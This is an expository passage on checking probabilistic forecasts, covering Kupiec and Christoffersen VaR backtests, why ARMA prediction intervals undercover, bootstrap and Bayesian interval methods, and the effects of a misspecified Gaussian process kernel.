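Here y lists the outcomes, μ their predictive means and C their predictive covariances. If the forecast is right, D follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per outcome. D is 1.1 for the first pair above and 20 for the second, compared with a critical value of 6.0.

Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, drew a curve from a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and sampled it with noise. They then fitted three kernels and checked each on 80 held-out points. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large if the forecast is right:

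| Fitted kernel | D (expected value 80) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 129 | 0.0004 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 85.8 | 0.31 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 (true) | 80.7 | 0.46 |

The check showed that the squared exponential kernel was wrong but missed the milder error of using ν = 5/2. Because D is a total, errors that are too large in some places can also cancel errors that are too small in others. Graziani and Ngom transform the errors into independent standard normal components, convert these to values between 0 and 1, and fit a Beta distribution, which is uniform when both its parameters equal 1. Parameter values below 1 give a U shape, and values above 1 give a hump. The estimates were 0.63 and 0.76 for the squared exponential kernel, and 0.94 and 0.95 for the Matérn with ν = 5/2.

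Graziani and Ngom stress that such a check applies only to the kind of points held out. Widely spaced points, for example, may not validate predictions over short distances. By the same reasoning, a kernel that fills gaps well still needs a test on points later than the training data before anyone forecasts with it.

### Counting losses beyond the VaR

Banks' risk models often face a simpler check, which counts exceptions, the days when the loss exceeds the VaR. The test that Kupiec (1995) introduced in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* compares the observed share of exceptions with the stated rate π. For k exceptions in n days, the statistic is

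LR = 2·[k·log((k/n)/π) + (n − k)·log((1 − k/n)/(1 − π))]

where the first term is 0 if k is 0. The 5% critical value is 3.84, from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With 250 days and a stated rate of 1%, LR is 5.0 for no exceptions, 3.6 for six and 5.5 for seven. It stays below 3.84 for every count from one to six, so the test rejects the model only if there are no exceptions or at least seven.

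If exceptions are independent and the true rate is 2%, the probability of none is 0.98²⁵⁰, or 0.6%. The binomial probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* put the chance of six or fewer at 76.4%, which leaves 23.6% for seven or more. The test's power is the sum of 0.6% and 23.6%, or about 24%. The same calculation for other true rates gives:

| True rate | No exceptions | Seven or more | Model rejected |
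|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 8.1% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| 3% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

A bank whose losses exceed the VaR twice as often as stated would therefore pass in about three years out of four. The nominal 5% test also rejects a correct model 9.5% of the time, mostly in years with no exceptions. With 1,000 days of data, the test detects a true rate of 2% about 78% of the time.

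The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, acknowledges that no single threshold makes both kinds of error rare, so it uses three zones. A model with up to four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. Capital requirements rise through the amber zone. A model with a true exception rate of 2% falls in the green zone 44% of the time.

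Heavy tails can make an error in volatility harder to detect, which fits the warning in Bank Underground's *Testing the test* (2016) that the distribution of profits and losses affects how often wrong models pass. Suppose a bank uses the correct shape for the return distribution but a volatility 10% too low. Losses will exceed its 1% VaR with probability 1.8% if returns are normal, but only 1.5% if they follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

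Kupiec's test also ignores when the exceptions happen. A constant VaR can have the right number of exceptions over ten years even if they are concentrated in one crisis. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the exception rate on days after an exception with the rate on all other days. Its likelihood ratio for independence has one degree of freedom, and adding Kupiec's statistic gives a joint test with two. Malecka (2021), in *Testing for a serial correlation*, describes Christoffersen's test as the industry standard but says its power is unsatisfactory. One reason is that it detects dependence only between consecutive days. If there are three exceptions in 250 days and two fall on consecutive days, the independence statistic is about 5.4, which is enough to reject independence. With one day without an exception between those two, the statistic falls to about 0.1.

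Exception counts also do not measure how large the losses are. Berkowitz proposed a tail version of the likelihood ratio test that uses the size of each loss beyond the VaR. Expected Shortfall, a related measure, is the average loss beyond the VaR. Wang and Yu (2026) point out in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* that counting losses above the Expected Shortfall forecast has the same weakness. The count does not change if the worst losses become larger but no more frequent.

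### Estimated parameters and repeated searches

A fitted model also fits some of the noise in the data, so its residuals look more like white noise than they should. For an AR(1), the standard error of the first residual autocorrelation is about |φ|/√n, not the usual 1/√n. In Cryer and Chan's colour example, with φ = 0.57 and 35 observations, it is 0.10 instead of 0.17. A residual autocorrelation of 0.25 would therefore be about two and a half standard errors from zero but still lie inside the usual limits of ±0.33.

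Tests of shape have the same problem. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and assumed distribution functions, multiplied by √n. Its 5% critical value is 1.36 for a distribution fixed in advance, but about 0.89 for a normal distribution whose mean and variance are estimated from the same data. Anyone who uses 1.36 with estimated parameters will almost never reject normality.

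On new data, estimation error has the opposite effect. It slightly shifts the intervals or gives them the wrong width, so a test may reject a model family that is correct. Diebold and colleagues ignore parameter uncertainty, partly because financial samples are often large enough to make it negligible. Lejeune's test adjusts for this uncertainty.

Repeated testing causes further errors. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of rejecting a correct model at least once. Trying many models creates the opposite risk of accepting a wrong one. If a test has 90% power against each of ten wrong models and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

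Repeating a test every day until it rejects also raises the false-alarm rate. Wang and Yu avoid this with a running statistic whose expected value is at most 1 whenever monitoring stops, provided the Expected Shortfall forecasts are adequate and their model assumptions hold. Rejecting when the statistic reaches 20 then keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5% over the whole monitoring period. They also show this guarantee can fail if the tester inserts an estimated VaR into the standard version of the statistic.

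Testing on new data helps guard against such searches, and Hansen and Timmermann (2015) call this a key motivation for out-of-sample tests. The protection weakens if the forecaster repeatedly uses the same test data to choose a model.

### What no check reaches

Some assumptions cannot be fully checked, even with more data and better tests. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (Freedman, 2009) showed that tests of a model's assumptions have little power unless the alternatives are narrowly defined. A forecaster can test for a particular form of dependence, such as autocorrelation or a threshold effect, but cannot rule out every other form. For example, a fixed rule determines each number from a computer's random number generator, yet the numbers pass the usual tests of independence.

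The record contains almost no information about quantiles beyond its extremes. Suppose a forecaster estimates that losses above a certain level occur on average once in 10,000 days, but the true frequency is five times that. The chance of seeing no such loss in 1,000 days is 61%, compared with 90% if the forecast is right, so a record without one barely helps to tell the two cases apart. Any estimate of such rare losses depends on an assumed shape for the tail, which can fit every observed loss and still be wrong for larger ones.

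A forecaster also cannot test in advance whether the process will stay stable after the sample ends. They can split the past into periods and check whether the coefficients changed between them, but this cannot show that the town's largest factory will stay open. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, considers structural breaks, rather than limited information, the key problem in economic forecasting. Tests on new data detect a break only after it has affected some forecasts.

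Forecasters can detect other failures, but only if they think to check the right circumstances. Suppose the 95% intervals for a town's electricity demand contain 96.5% of outcomes on ordinary days but only 40% on ten public holidays. Average coverage is still about 95%, and because the holidays are far apart, tests of consecutive days would probably miss the problem too. A forecaster who compared holidays with other days would find it quickly. More generally, Christoffersen notes that exceptions, the outcomes that fall outside the interval, should be uncorrelated with anything known when the forecast was made, but no forecaster can test every such variable.

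A good test record does not prove that the forecaster knows anything about the process. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, find that someone who knows nothing about it can pass many tests by choosing forecasts strategically.

### Rejection and usefulness

Statisticians often reply that acceptance is the wrong aim, since every model is an approximation and a test with enough data will reject it. Suppose innovations follow a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, and the forecast is normal with the same variance. The excess kurtosis of 0.23 adds about 2 to the Jarque-Bera statistic with 1,000 observations, but about 22 with 10,000. The test would nearly always reject the normal model on the larger sample, although the model's 1% VaR is only 2% too low. With 50 observations, a seriously wrong model can pass the test.

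Proper scores on new data are a better guide to which forecast to use, because they measure how much an error worsens the forecast rather than whether the error is detectable. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, compare forecasts using the Kullback-Leibler information criterion (KLIC), which is the expected difference in log score between the true distribution and a forecast. The true distribution is unknown, but its score cancels out when the forecaster subtracts one forecast's KLIC from another's. The comparison is useful even if neither model is correct.

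Comparing forecasts by their scores also takes a lot of data. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, asks how long the test period must be for a given improvement to be significant. Suppose one forecast's log score is better by 0.02 a day on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.3. The advantage reaches two standard errors only after 900 independent days.

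Diebold and colleagues proved that no ranking of two wrong forecasts suits every user. For example, if the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a user who needs only the mean should prefer a forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A user who needs the average squared value should prefer the second, because its value of 2 is closer to the true value of 1 than the first forecast's 4.

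A score only compares the available candidates, so the best-scoring forecast may still be badly calibrated in the part of the distribution that matters. A bank that chooses its model by average CRPS still needs to count how often losses exceed the model's value-at-risk forecast.

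## Why do ARMA prediction intervals miss more often than they claim?

An ARMA model can fit past data well and still give prediction intervals that contain far fewer new outcomes than stated. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*, checked intervals from several methods on 1,001 series. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share on the data used for fitting, but much higher on new data for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. The good result on the fitting data is weak evidence that the intervals are reliable, because software estimates the innovation variance from the residuals, so the intervals have roughly the right width for those residuals.

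Gardner (1988) reports in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* that Lusk and Belhadjali tested ARMA models on 111 of these series and found that 95% intervals contained only about 80% of new observations. Gardner's own test used exponential smoothing on all 1,001 series, and normal 95% intervals contained 78.2%. The often-quoted range of 71% to 87%, which Hyndman gives in *Prediction intervals too narrow* on R-bloggers, also comes from exponential smoothing, in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002).

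ARIMA models with automatically chosen orders did somewhat better on the 3,003 series of a later competition, M3. In freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016), their 95% intervals contained 88% of outcomes and their 80% intervals 74%. If errors are normal and centred on zero, a 95% interval that contains 88% of outcomes implies that the errors' standard deviation is 1.26 times the stated value. If the same interval contains 80%, the standard deviation is 1.53 times the stated value, and the variance is more than double.

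Chatfield lists the likely causes. Four apply to ARMA models: estimated parameters, wrongly chosen orders, non-normal errors (including outliers), and change in the process.

### Estimated parameters

A plug-in interval allows for future innovations but not for errors in the estimated coefficients. In one-step forecasts, those errors raise the forecast error variance above the innovation variance σ² by a fraction of roughly k/n, where k is the number of estimated coefficients, including the mean, and n is the number of observations. An AR(1) with an estimated mean has two coefficients, so with 50 observations the variance rises by about 4%, and coverage of a 95% interval falls to 94.5%. If the software also divides the sum of squared residuals by 50 instead of 48, it understates σ² by another 4%, and coverage falls to about 94.0%. The variance would have to rise by 134% for coverage to fall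 to 80%.

Simulations agree that this cause is small unless the series is very short. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (1999), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, generated series from an AR(2) with normal innovations and fitted a model of the correct order. Standard 95% intervals had this average coverage:

| Observations | One step ahead | Three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.2% | 87.4% |
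| 50 | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 93.7% |

The loss is larger three steps ahead because the forecaster applies the estimated coefficients repeatedly. The effects of innovations in the AR(2) model also fade very slowly, and this persistence makes long-range intervals sensitive to small estimation errors.

The earlier AR(1) example, with φ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, had a long-run variance of 2.78. With φ = 0.9, it would be 5.26. Short samples tend to make φ look too small, because the estimated mean lies in the middle of the observed values and the series therefore seems to return to its mean faster than it really does. A standard approximation for this bias is −(1 + 3φ)/n. With φ = 0.9 and 50 observations, the average estimate is about 0.83. Suppose the forecaster estimates 0.8 but happens to know the mean and σ²:

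| Horizon | Stated error variance | Actual error variance | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 94.4% |
| 5 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 88.7% |
| 10 | 2.75 | 4.93 | 85.6% |
| Limit | 2.78 | 5.26 | 84.6% |

If the forecaster also has to estimate the mean from those 50 observations, the estimate has a variance of about 1.6, which raises the actual error variance at long horizons to 6.9 and lowers coverage to 79%. Estimation error alone can explain coverage as low as Lusk and Belhadjali found, but only for persistent series forecast far ahead from a short record. The underlying difficulty, which Smith and Jarvis (2015) describe in *Prediction Intervals with ARIMA Processes*, is that a record that stays within a narrow range may come from a process that returns quickly to the middle of that range or, almost as plausibly, from one that returns slowly to a distant value.

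A trend has a similar effect. A random walk with drift adds a constant at each step, and an error in estimating that constant shifts the forecast by an amount proportional to the horizon h. The forecast variance is therefore hσ²·(1 + h/(n − 1)), while the plug-in variance is only hσ². R-bloggers shows the difference for a simulated series of 50 observations. Forty steps ahead, the correct interval is 35% wider than the plug-in interval, which would cover only 85% of outcomes.

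In Gardner's test, coverage fell from 86.2% one step ahead to 71.8% six steps ahead, which fits this account of long horizons. But 86.2% at one step is already much lower than estimated coefficients would normally produce, so there must be other causes.

### Chosen orders

Forecasters usually choose the orders p, d and q from the same data they use to estimate the coefficients, but the standard interval formula assumes the orders are known. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (freerangestats.info, 2016) isolates the effect of this assumption using 10,000 series simulated from an ARIMA(1,1,1). Each model used 90 observations to forecast the next ten. With the correct orders supplied, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. Coverage was noticeably lower when an algorithm chose the orders, and the gap widened with the horizon. The likely reason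 is a wrong choice of d, which matters most at long horizons.

Chatfield describes a real series for which an AR(2) and an ARIMA(1,1,0) both fitted plausibly. The ARIMA intervals were wider by far more than parameter uncertainty could explain. The series then rose sharply, and both models' point forecasts were poor. Chatfield judges the wider intervals more realistic, although an analyst might have taken their width as a sign of a bad model.

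Searching for a good fit also makes the residuals too small, because the chosen model fits better partly by fitting noise. When Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a series of airline passenger numbers, the one-step errors on new data were typically about twice as large as the errors in fitting. If new errors are normal but twice as large as the errors used to calculate a 95% interval, the interval covers only 67% of outcomes. This is an extreme case, because neural networks have many more parameters than a typical ARMA model.

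### Non-normal errors and outliers

Heavy tails alone have little effect on the coverage of 95% intervals. If the innovations follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the forecaster knows their variance, a normal 95% interval for the next value covers 94.7% of outcomes. The effect is much larger at more extreme levels, such as the 0.1% VaR in the GARCH example.

Skewness mainly affects which side the misses fall on. Pascual and colleagues repeated their simulation, drawing one in ten innovations from a normal distribution centred far above the rest. With 100 observations, the standard 95% interval covered 90.2% of outcomes one step ahead, while 9.8% fell above it and 0.01% below. More data barely changed coverage, which was 90.0% with 25 observations. Non-normal errors can also make coverage too high. With strongly skewed exponential innovations, the nominal 80% interval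 covered 88.4% of outcomes.

An outlier's effect depends on when it occurs. Suppose σ is 1 and a clerk mistakenly adds 10 to the latest observation. The next forecast from an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 would be 8 too high, so the interval would almost certainly miss. A random walk's forecasts would be 10 too high at every horizon. A large innovation in the middle of the record makes later intervals too wide. One innovation of 10 among 50 would raise the estimated variance from about 1 to about 3.

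The M3 results suggest that non-normal errors are part of the reason. The 80% intervals covered 74% of outcomes, which implies errors 1.14 times as large as stated, while the coverage of the 95% intervals implies errors 1.26 times as large. The two factors would agree if every error were normal and larger than stated by the same proportion. The pooled errors therefore have heavier tails than the forecasts assume, either within individual series or because the forecasts for a few series were badly wrong. For some series, the intervals missed every outcome. Chatfield recommends 90% or 80% intervals partly to avoid such problems in the tails, but this does not help a user who needs to forecast extreme outcomes.

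### A change in the process

The remaining cause is that the process may stop following the model, even if the model was once correct. Gardner found that many M-competition series changed the direction of their trend after the forecasts were made. In one quarterly series, the model used 56 observations to forecast the next eight. The trend then changed drastically, and only three of the eight outcomes fell inside the normal 95% intervals.

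The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in the 1990s that shifts in the long-run mean or in a trend cause most serious forecast failures. Changes in the other coefficients usually do less harm. After a shift in the mean, a model with a fixed mean keeps forecasting a return to the old one.

For example, take the AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and σ² = 1 again, and let its long-run mean μ rise from 0 to 5, which is three long-run standard deviations. The forecaster continues to use μ = 0. One step ahead, the forecast is 0.8·x(t), while the new expected value is 0.8·x(t) + 1. At horizon h, the average error is 5·(1 − 0.8ʰ):

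| Horizon | Average error | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 83% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 43% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 23% |
| Limit | 5.0 | 15% |

New observations update x(t) but not μ, so a forecaster who never refits the model still makes the same average errors years after the shift.

Suppose instead that φ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the mean stays at 0. The old model then predicts too slow a return to the mean. Its forecasts are too high when the series is above the mean and too low when it is below, and its errors average zero because both happen equally often. Its long-range intervals become too wide because the series now varies less. If φ rises to 0.9, the intervals become too narrow, as in the earlier table, but the forecasts are still unbiased.

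Refitting helps only slowly after a shift in the mean. With 50 observations from before the shift and ten from well after it, the average of the data is still only about 0.8. Mixing two levels also makes the series look more persistent, which pushes the estimate of φ towards 1. That estimate is wrong for both periods, but it weakens the forecasts' pull towards the wrong mean and widens the long-range intervals.

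### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A bootstrap simulates new data by drawing at random from the residuals. The simplest version replaces the normal distribution with these draws but keeps the estimated coefficients fixed, so it addresses only the shape of the errors. On the M3 series, nominal 95% intervals from ARIMA models covered 86% of the actual values with this bootstrap, slightly less than the 88% covered with the normal formula.

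Pascual and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the coefficients. Their procedure for an autoregression is:

1. Fit the model and collect the residuals, centred on zero and slightly rescaled.
2. Generate an artificial series from the fitted equation and randomly drawn residuals, then estimate the coefficients again from that series.
3. Starting from the last real observations, generate a future value with the new coefficients and fresh residuals.
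4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the future values as the interval.

Some earlier methods had to run the model backwards in time so that every artificial series ended with the real final observations. Pascual and colleagues avoid this by using the real observations only in step 3, which lets the method handle moving-average terms. With the skewed innovations and 100 observations, one-step coverage rose from 90.2% to 93.8%, and the misses were split almost equally between the two sides. With normal innovations and only 25 observations, three-step coverage rose from 87.4% to 89.3%, which left much of the shortfall.

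This bootstrap still treats the orders as known. Lu and Wang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Interval for ARMA Models with Unknown Orders*, choose the orders again for each artificial series, so the final interval combines many models. For an ARMA(1,1) with 50 observations, coverage of the 95% interval rose from 90.4% to 96.6%, and the interval became 13% wider. But they drew the test outcomes from the fitted model, not the true process, so their coverage figures do not include the full effect of wrong coefficients. The intervals also did not narrow steadily as the sample grew, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

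Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution for the parameters given the data. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, simulate from an approximation to it. They repeatedly draw an innovation variance, then a set of coefficients, then a future path. Coefficients that fit the data almost equally well therefore all contribute to the forecast. The method assumes normal errors and a correctly chosen model.

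Bayesian model averaging extends this to the orders by weighting each model's predictive distribution by the model's probability. In the earlier comparison, the 95% intervals fifty steps ahead were ±6.3 for an AR(1) with φ = 0.95 and ±13.9 for a random walk. If the two models are equally probable and the latest value equals the mean, the combined 95% interval is ±11.6. It is close to the wider interval because nearly all the extreme outcomes come from the random walk.

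Chatfield cites David Draper's study of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the oil price in 1990. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty about the future given the selected model. An interval based on that part alone would be less than half as wide as one based on the total. But averaging across models can include only the models on the list, and a future shift may follow none of them.

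A cruder combination, tested on the M3 series, ran from the lower of the ARIMA and exponential smoothing intervals' lower limits to the higher of their upper limits. Its nominal 95% intervals contained 94% of outcomes, and its 80% intervals contained 83%. No theory guarantees this result, since the extra width happened to match the uncertainty that the original intervals left out.

### Intervals from past forecast errors

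Another approach builds the interval from the model's past forecast errors. W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman proposed it in 1971, when the computation was a serious burden. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, fit the model to a fixed-length window of observations, forecast h steps ahead and record the error. They move the window forward one step and repeat. The interval for a new forecast runs from the forecast plus the 2.5% quantile of these errors to the forecast plus the 97.5% quantile.

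The recorded errors include the effects of wrong coefficients, wrong orders and non-normal innovations, so the method does not need a correct model. If the forecasts have been too low by 3 on average, the interval moves up accordingly. Lee and Scholtes prove that coverage approaches the nominal level for any forecasting rule with a fixed window if the process is stationary and ergodic (roughly, its long-run behaviour can be learned from one long record) and the errors have a well-behaved distribution.

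The method needs a fairly long record. Lee and Scholtes found it reasonably reliable up to ten steps ahead with more than 120 observations. With exactly 120, a window of 60 and a horizon of ten, there are only 51 forecast errors, and the second smallest and second largest set the limits of the 95% interval. These errors also overlap in time, so they contain less information than 51 independent ones.

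The guarantee is for average coverage and may not hold under current conditions. After a market crash, the interval would barely widen at first, because most recorded errors come from calmer days. Past errors also cannot reflect a shift in the mean that has not happened yet.

Gardner's method needs less computation. It measures the spread of the fitted model's errors separately at each horizon, then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any distribution with finite variance can produce values far from its mean. The resulting 95% interval extends 4.47 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96. Across the 1,001 series, these intervals contained 96.4% of outcomes. If the stated standard deviation were correct and the errors normal, the intervals would have contained more than 99.99%, so coverage was near 95% only because larger errors on new data offset the extra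 width. Gardner acknowledges that this may not happen elsewhere, and Chatfield adds that such intervals can be too wide to be useful.

### Forecasts that recover after a break

None of these methods stops a model from forecasting a return to an outdated mean. A simple alternative is to forecast that the series will stay at its latest value, which requires no estimate of the mean. In the example where μ rises from 0 to 5, the average squared errors are as follows, once the series has settled around its new mean:

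| Forecast | 1 step, no shift | 1 step, after shift | 10 steps, no shift | 10 steps, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) with the old mean | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 22.67 |
| Latest value | 1.11 | 1.11 | 4.96 | 4.96 |

Using the latest value as the forecast adds little to the average squared error one step ahead, but nearly doubles it ten steps ahead when no shift has occurred. Multiplying this forecast's one-step error variance by ten would again make the ten-step interval too wide, here by 50%.

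Clements and Hendry also studied intercept correction, which keeps the model but adds its recent errors to the next forecast. In the example, the one-step errors average 1 after the shift. Adding the latest error removes this bias but also brings in that period's innovation, so the average squared error is still 2. Adding the average of the last four errors reduces it to 1.25, once all four come from after the shift. When there has been no shift, the same four-error correction raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25.

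## What happens to a Gaussian process forecast when the kernel is wrong?

A wrong kernel can damage a Gaussian process forecast twice. It gives past observations the wrong weights in the predictive mean, and it produces a predictive variance that would be correct only if those weights were the best ones. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, separates the resulting error into two terms. Let w be the weights from the fitted kernel, w₀ the weights from the true kernel, and C the true covariance matrix of the observations. Then

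actual error variance = best achievable variance + (w − w₀)ᵀ·C·(w − w₀)

The terms add because the error of the best prediction is uncorrelated with every observation. The fitted model's variance formula omits the second term, which is never negative, and calculates the first from the wrong kernel.

Suppose that, of the two kernels compared earlier, the exponential is the true one, so the series is an AR(1), but the forecaster uses the squared exponential. With two noise-free observations, the forecast weights are 1.31 and −0.64 instead of the correct 0.80 and 0. The wrong weights raise the forecast error variance from its minimum of 1.00 to 1.41, while the model's predictive variance is only 0.59.

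| Observations used | Stated variance | Actual variance | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 63% |

More data makes this forecast more confident and less accurate, because a smooth kernel treats small differences between neighbouring values as information about the curve's direction. The example keeps the hyperparameters fixed. Refitting them would usually shorten the length scale or attribute some of the roughness to noise, which would reduce the error and overconfidence.

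### How far coverage falls

Rivera's simulations include that refitting, but they test interpolation in space rather than forecasting in time. Each setting had 1,000 simulated data sets, each containing 36, 49 or 100 noisy measurements of a random surface on a square. The task was to predict the surface at three unmeasured points. The fitted kernel was always squared exponential, while the true kernel was either squared exponential or a rougher Matérn kernel.

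Rivera compares five ways to estimate the error variance. The first is the usual plug-in estimate. Two bootstrap estimates add a term for uncertainty about the hyperparameters, and the second of them doubles that term. Both simulate from the fitted model, so they cannot reveal that its kernel family is wrong. The fourth estimate uses squared errors on held-out points. Rivera's own correction multiplies the plug-in variance by a smoothed ratio of held-out squared errors to stated variances. It also switches to a Student-t quantile if the held-out errors have heavy tails. With 100 measurements on a regular grid, the 95% intervals at the centre of the square had this coverage:

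| True kernel | Plug-in | Bootstrap | Doubled bootstrap | Held-out errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (correct) | 94% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 88% | 89% | 89% | 100% | 96% |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 82% | 84% | 85% | 100% | 94% |
| Exponential (ν = 1/2) | 63% | 66% | 69% | 99% | 86% |

In the last row, the actual error variance was about 4.3 times the plug-in estimate. More data did not help; with 36 measurements, plug-in coverage at the same point was 62%. Rivera argues that as measurements become denser, the error from estimating hyperparameters vanishes, but the second term in the decomposition does not if the fitted kernel has the wrong smoothness.

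The correction makes the intervals too wide when the kernel is right, partly because each held-out prediction uses only four-fifths of the data and so is less accurate than the final one. With 100 measurements on an irregular design, its 95% intervals covered nearly every outcome. The amount of widening is also a poor guide to whether the kernel is wrong. At the centre of the grid, the correction widened the average plug-in interval by 70% when the kernel was correct and by 73% when the true kernel was exponential. Much of the gain in coverage therefore comes from widening every interval, whether or not the kernel is wrong.

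These intervals are for the underlying surface, not for a new noisy measurement. When the fitted kernel is too smooth, maximum likelihood overestimates the noise variance because it treats some of the surface's roughness as measurement noise. An interval for a new measurement would include that inflated variance, so its coverage would probably fall less.

### Why good predictions can have bad intervals

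Multiplying both the kernel and the noise variance by four leaves the weight on every observation unchanged, so the point predictions stay the same but the intervals become twice as wide. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence that the scale of the uncertainty is right. Small errors in the weights also reduce accuracy only slightly, because the extra variance depends on their squares, so halving the errors cuts it to a quarter. In *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, Pion and Vazquez (2025) give an example with a standard test function and 150 observations, in which maximum-likelihood hyperparameters gave accurate predictions but poor calibration.

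Predictions are most robust to a wrong kernel when observations closely surround the target. A forecaster only has observations from before the target, and they get further from it as the horizon grows. If a stationary kernel pulls the sales forecast for a growing company back towards the company's past average, the point forecast fails too.

The smoothness parameter ν is hard to estimate because it describes how a curve changes over very short intervals. Monthly data, for example, contain no direct evidence about movements within a month, however many years they cover. A rough curve measured exactly can also produce almost the same data as a smooth curve measured with noise, so the likelihood may hardly change with ν. Many users therefore fix ν at a conventional value.

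Theory also gives reasons to distrust uncertainty statements after tuning on the same data. A credible set is a region that contains the unknown curve with a stated probability under the fitted model. Pion and Vazquez summarise three results:

- For noise-free interpolation in which maximum likelihood sets only the overall scale, Karvonen and colleagues (2020) showed that the error can exceed the stated standard deviation by at most a factor of order √n. The overconfidence can grow with the data, but only slowly.
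- Szabó and colleagues (2015) studied a simplified model of a curve in noise. Credible sets with the smoothness tuned by marginal likelihood cannot reach their nominal coverage for every curve in a broad class.
- Hadji and Szabó (2021) showed that with a squared exponential kernel and a tuned length scale, coverage can fall to zero for a large class of curves as data accumulate.

A curve can look smooth at the resolution of the data but have finer variation that tuning leaves out. The second and third results allow for repairs, such as enlarging the sets or excluding the curves whose apparent smoothness is most misleading. All three results concern recovering a fixed curve, often in the worst case, so they do not predict the coverage of a particular sales forecast.

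### The same kernel with and without priors

A Gaussian process whose kernel has the right components can still forecast badly if the hyperparameters are wrong. Corani and colleagues tested this on 1,695 monthly and 959 quarterly series from the M1 and M3 competitions. They fitted the same sum of kernels to every series, once by maximising the marginal likelihood and once with prior distributions on the hyperparameters. They set these priors using 350 other monthly series from M3. For example, the prior for the squared exponential length scale had a median of 3 years and a 95th percentile of about 15 years.

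| Median CRPS | With priors | Without priors | Automatic ARIMA | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| M1 quarterly | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| M3 monthly | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| M3 quarterly | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Without priors, the Gaussian process did worse than both classical methods in all four groups. With priors, it had the lowest median log score (lower is better) in every group, although its lead on the M3 quarterly series was negligible. The priors helped most on the M1 quarterly series, where the median series had only 40 training observations and the median log score improved from 2.66 to 1.07. Such a large change suggests the forecasts without priors were often far too confident, but Corani and colleagues do not report interval coverage.

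These comparisons date from 2020, before pretrained forecasting networks, so they are more useful as evidence about priors than as a ranking of current methods. They indicate that a flexible kernel with about a dozen hyperparameters needs more information than a short series contains, and that similar series can supply it. However, each fit started the optimiser only once, and the likelihood of a spectral mixture kernel has many local maxima. Some of the failures without priors may therefore have occurred because the optimiser stopped at a poor solution, rather than because the hyperparameters overfitted the data.

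### Searching for a kernel

A forecaster can search for a kernel instead of fixing one in advance. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoGP, a method that builds kernels from simple parts by adding them, multiplying them or switching between them at a changepoint. AutoGP keeps a weighted collection of candidate kernels and revises it as it processes more of the series. The forecast averages over the collection, so it can reflect uncertainty about, for example, whether a seasonal pattern will grow with the trend.

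Saad and colleagues tested AutoGP by forecasting 1,428 monthly M3 series up to 18 months ahead. Its 95% intervals had the best average score, by more than 6%, among methods that included automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and two neural networks. The score combines interval width with a penalty for outcomes outside the interval, so it does not show whether coverage was close to 95%. For each method, Saad and colleagues also report the lowest error from ten random seeds, which favours methods whose results vary between runs. A forecaster could not know in advance which seed would give the lowest error. AutoGP's search took about 35 seconds per series, compared with 13 for automatic ARIMA.

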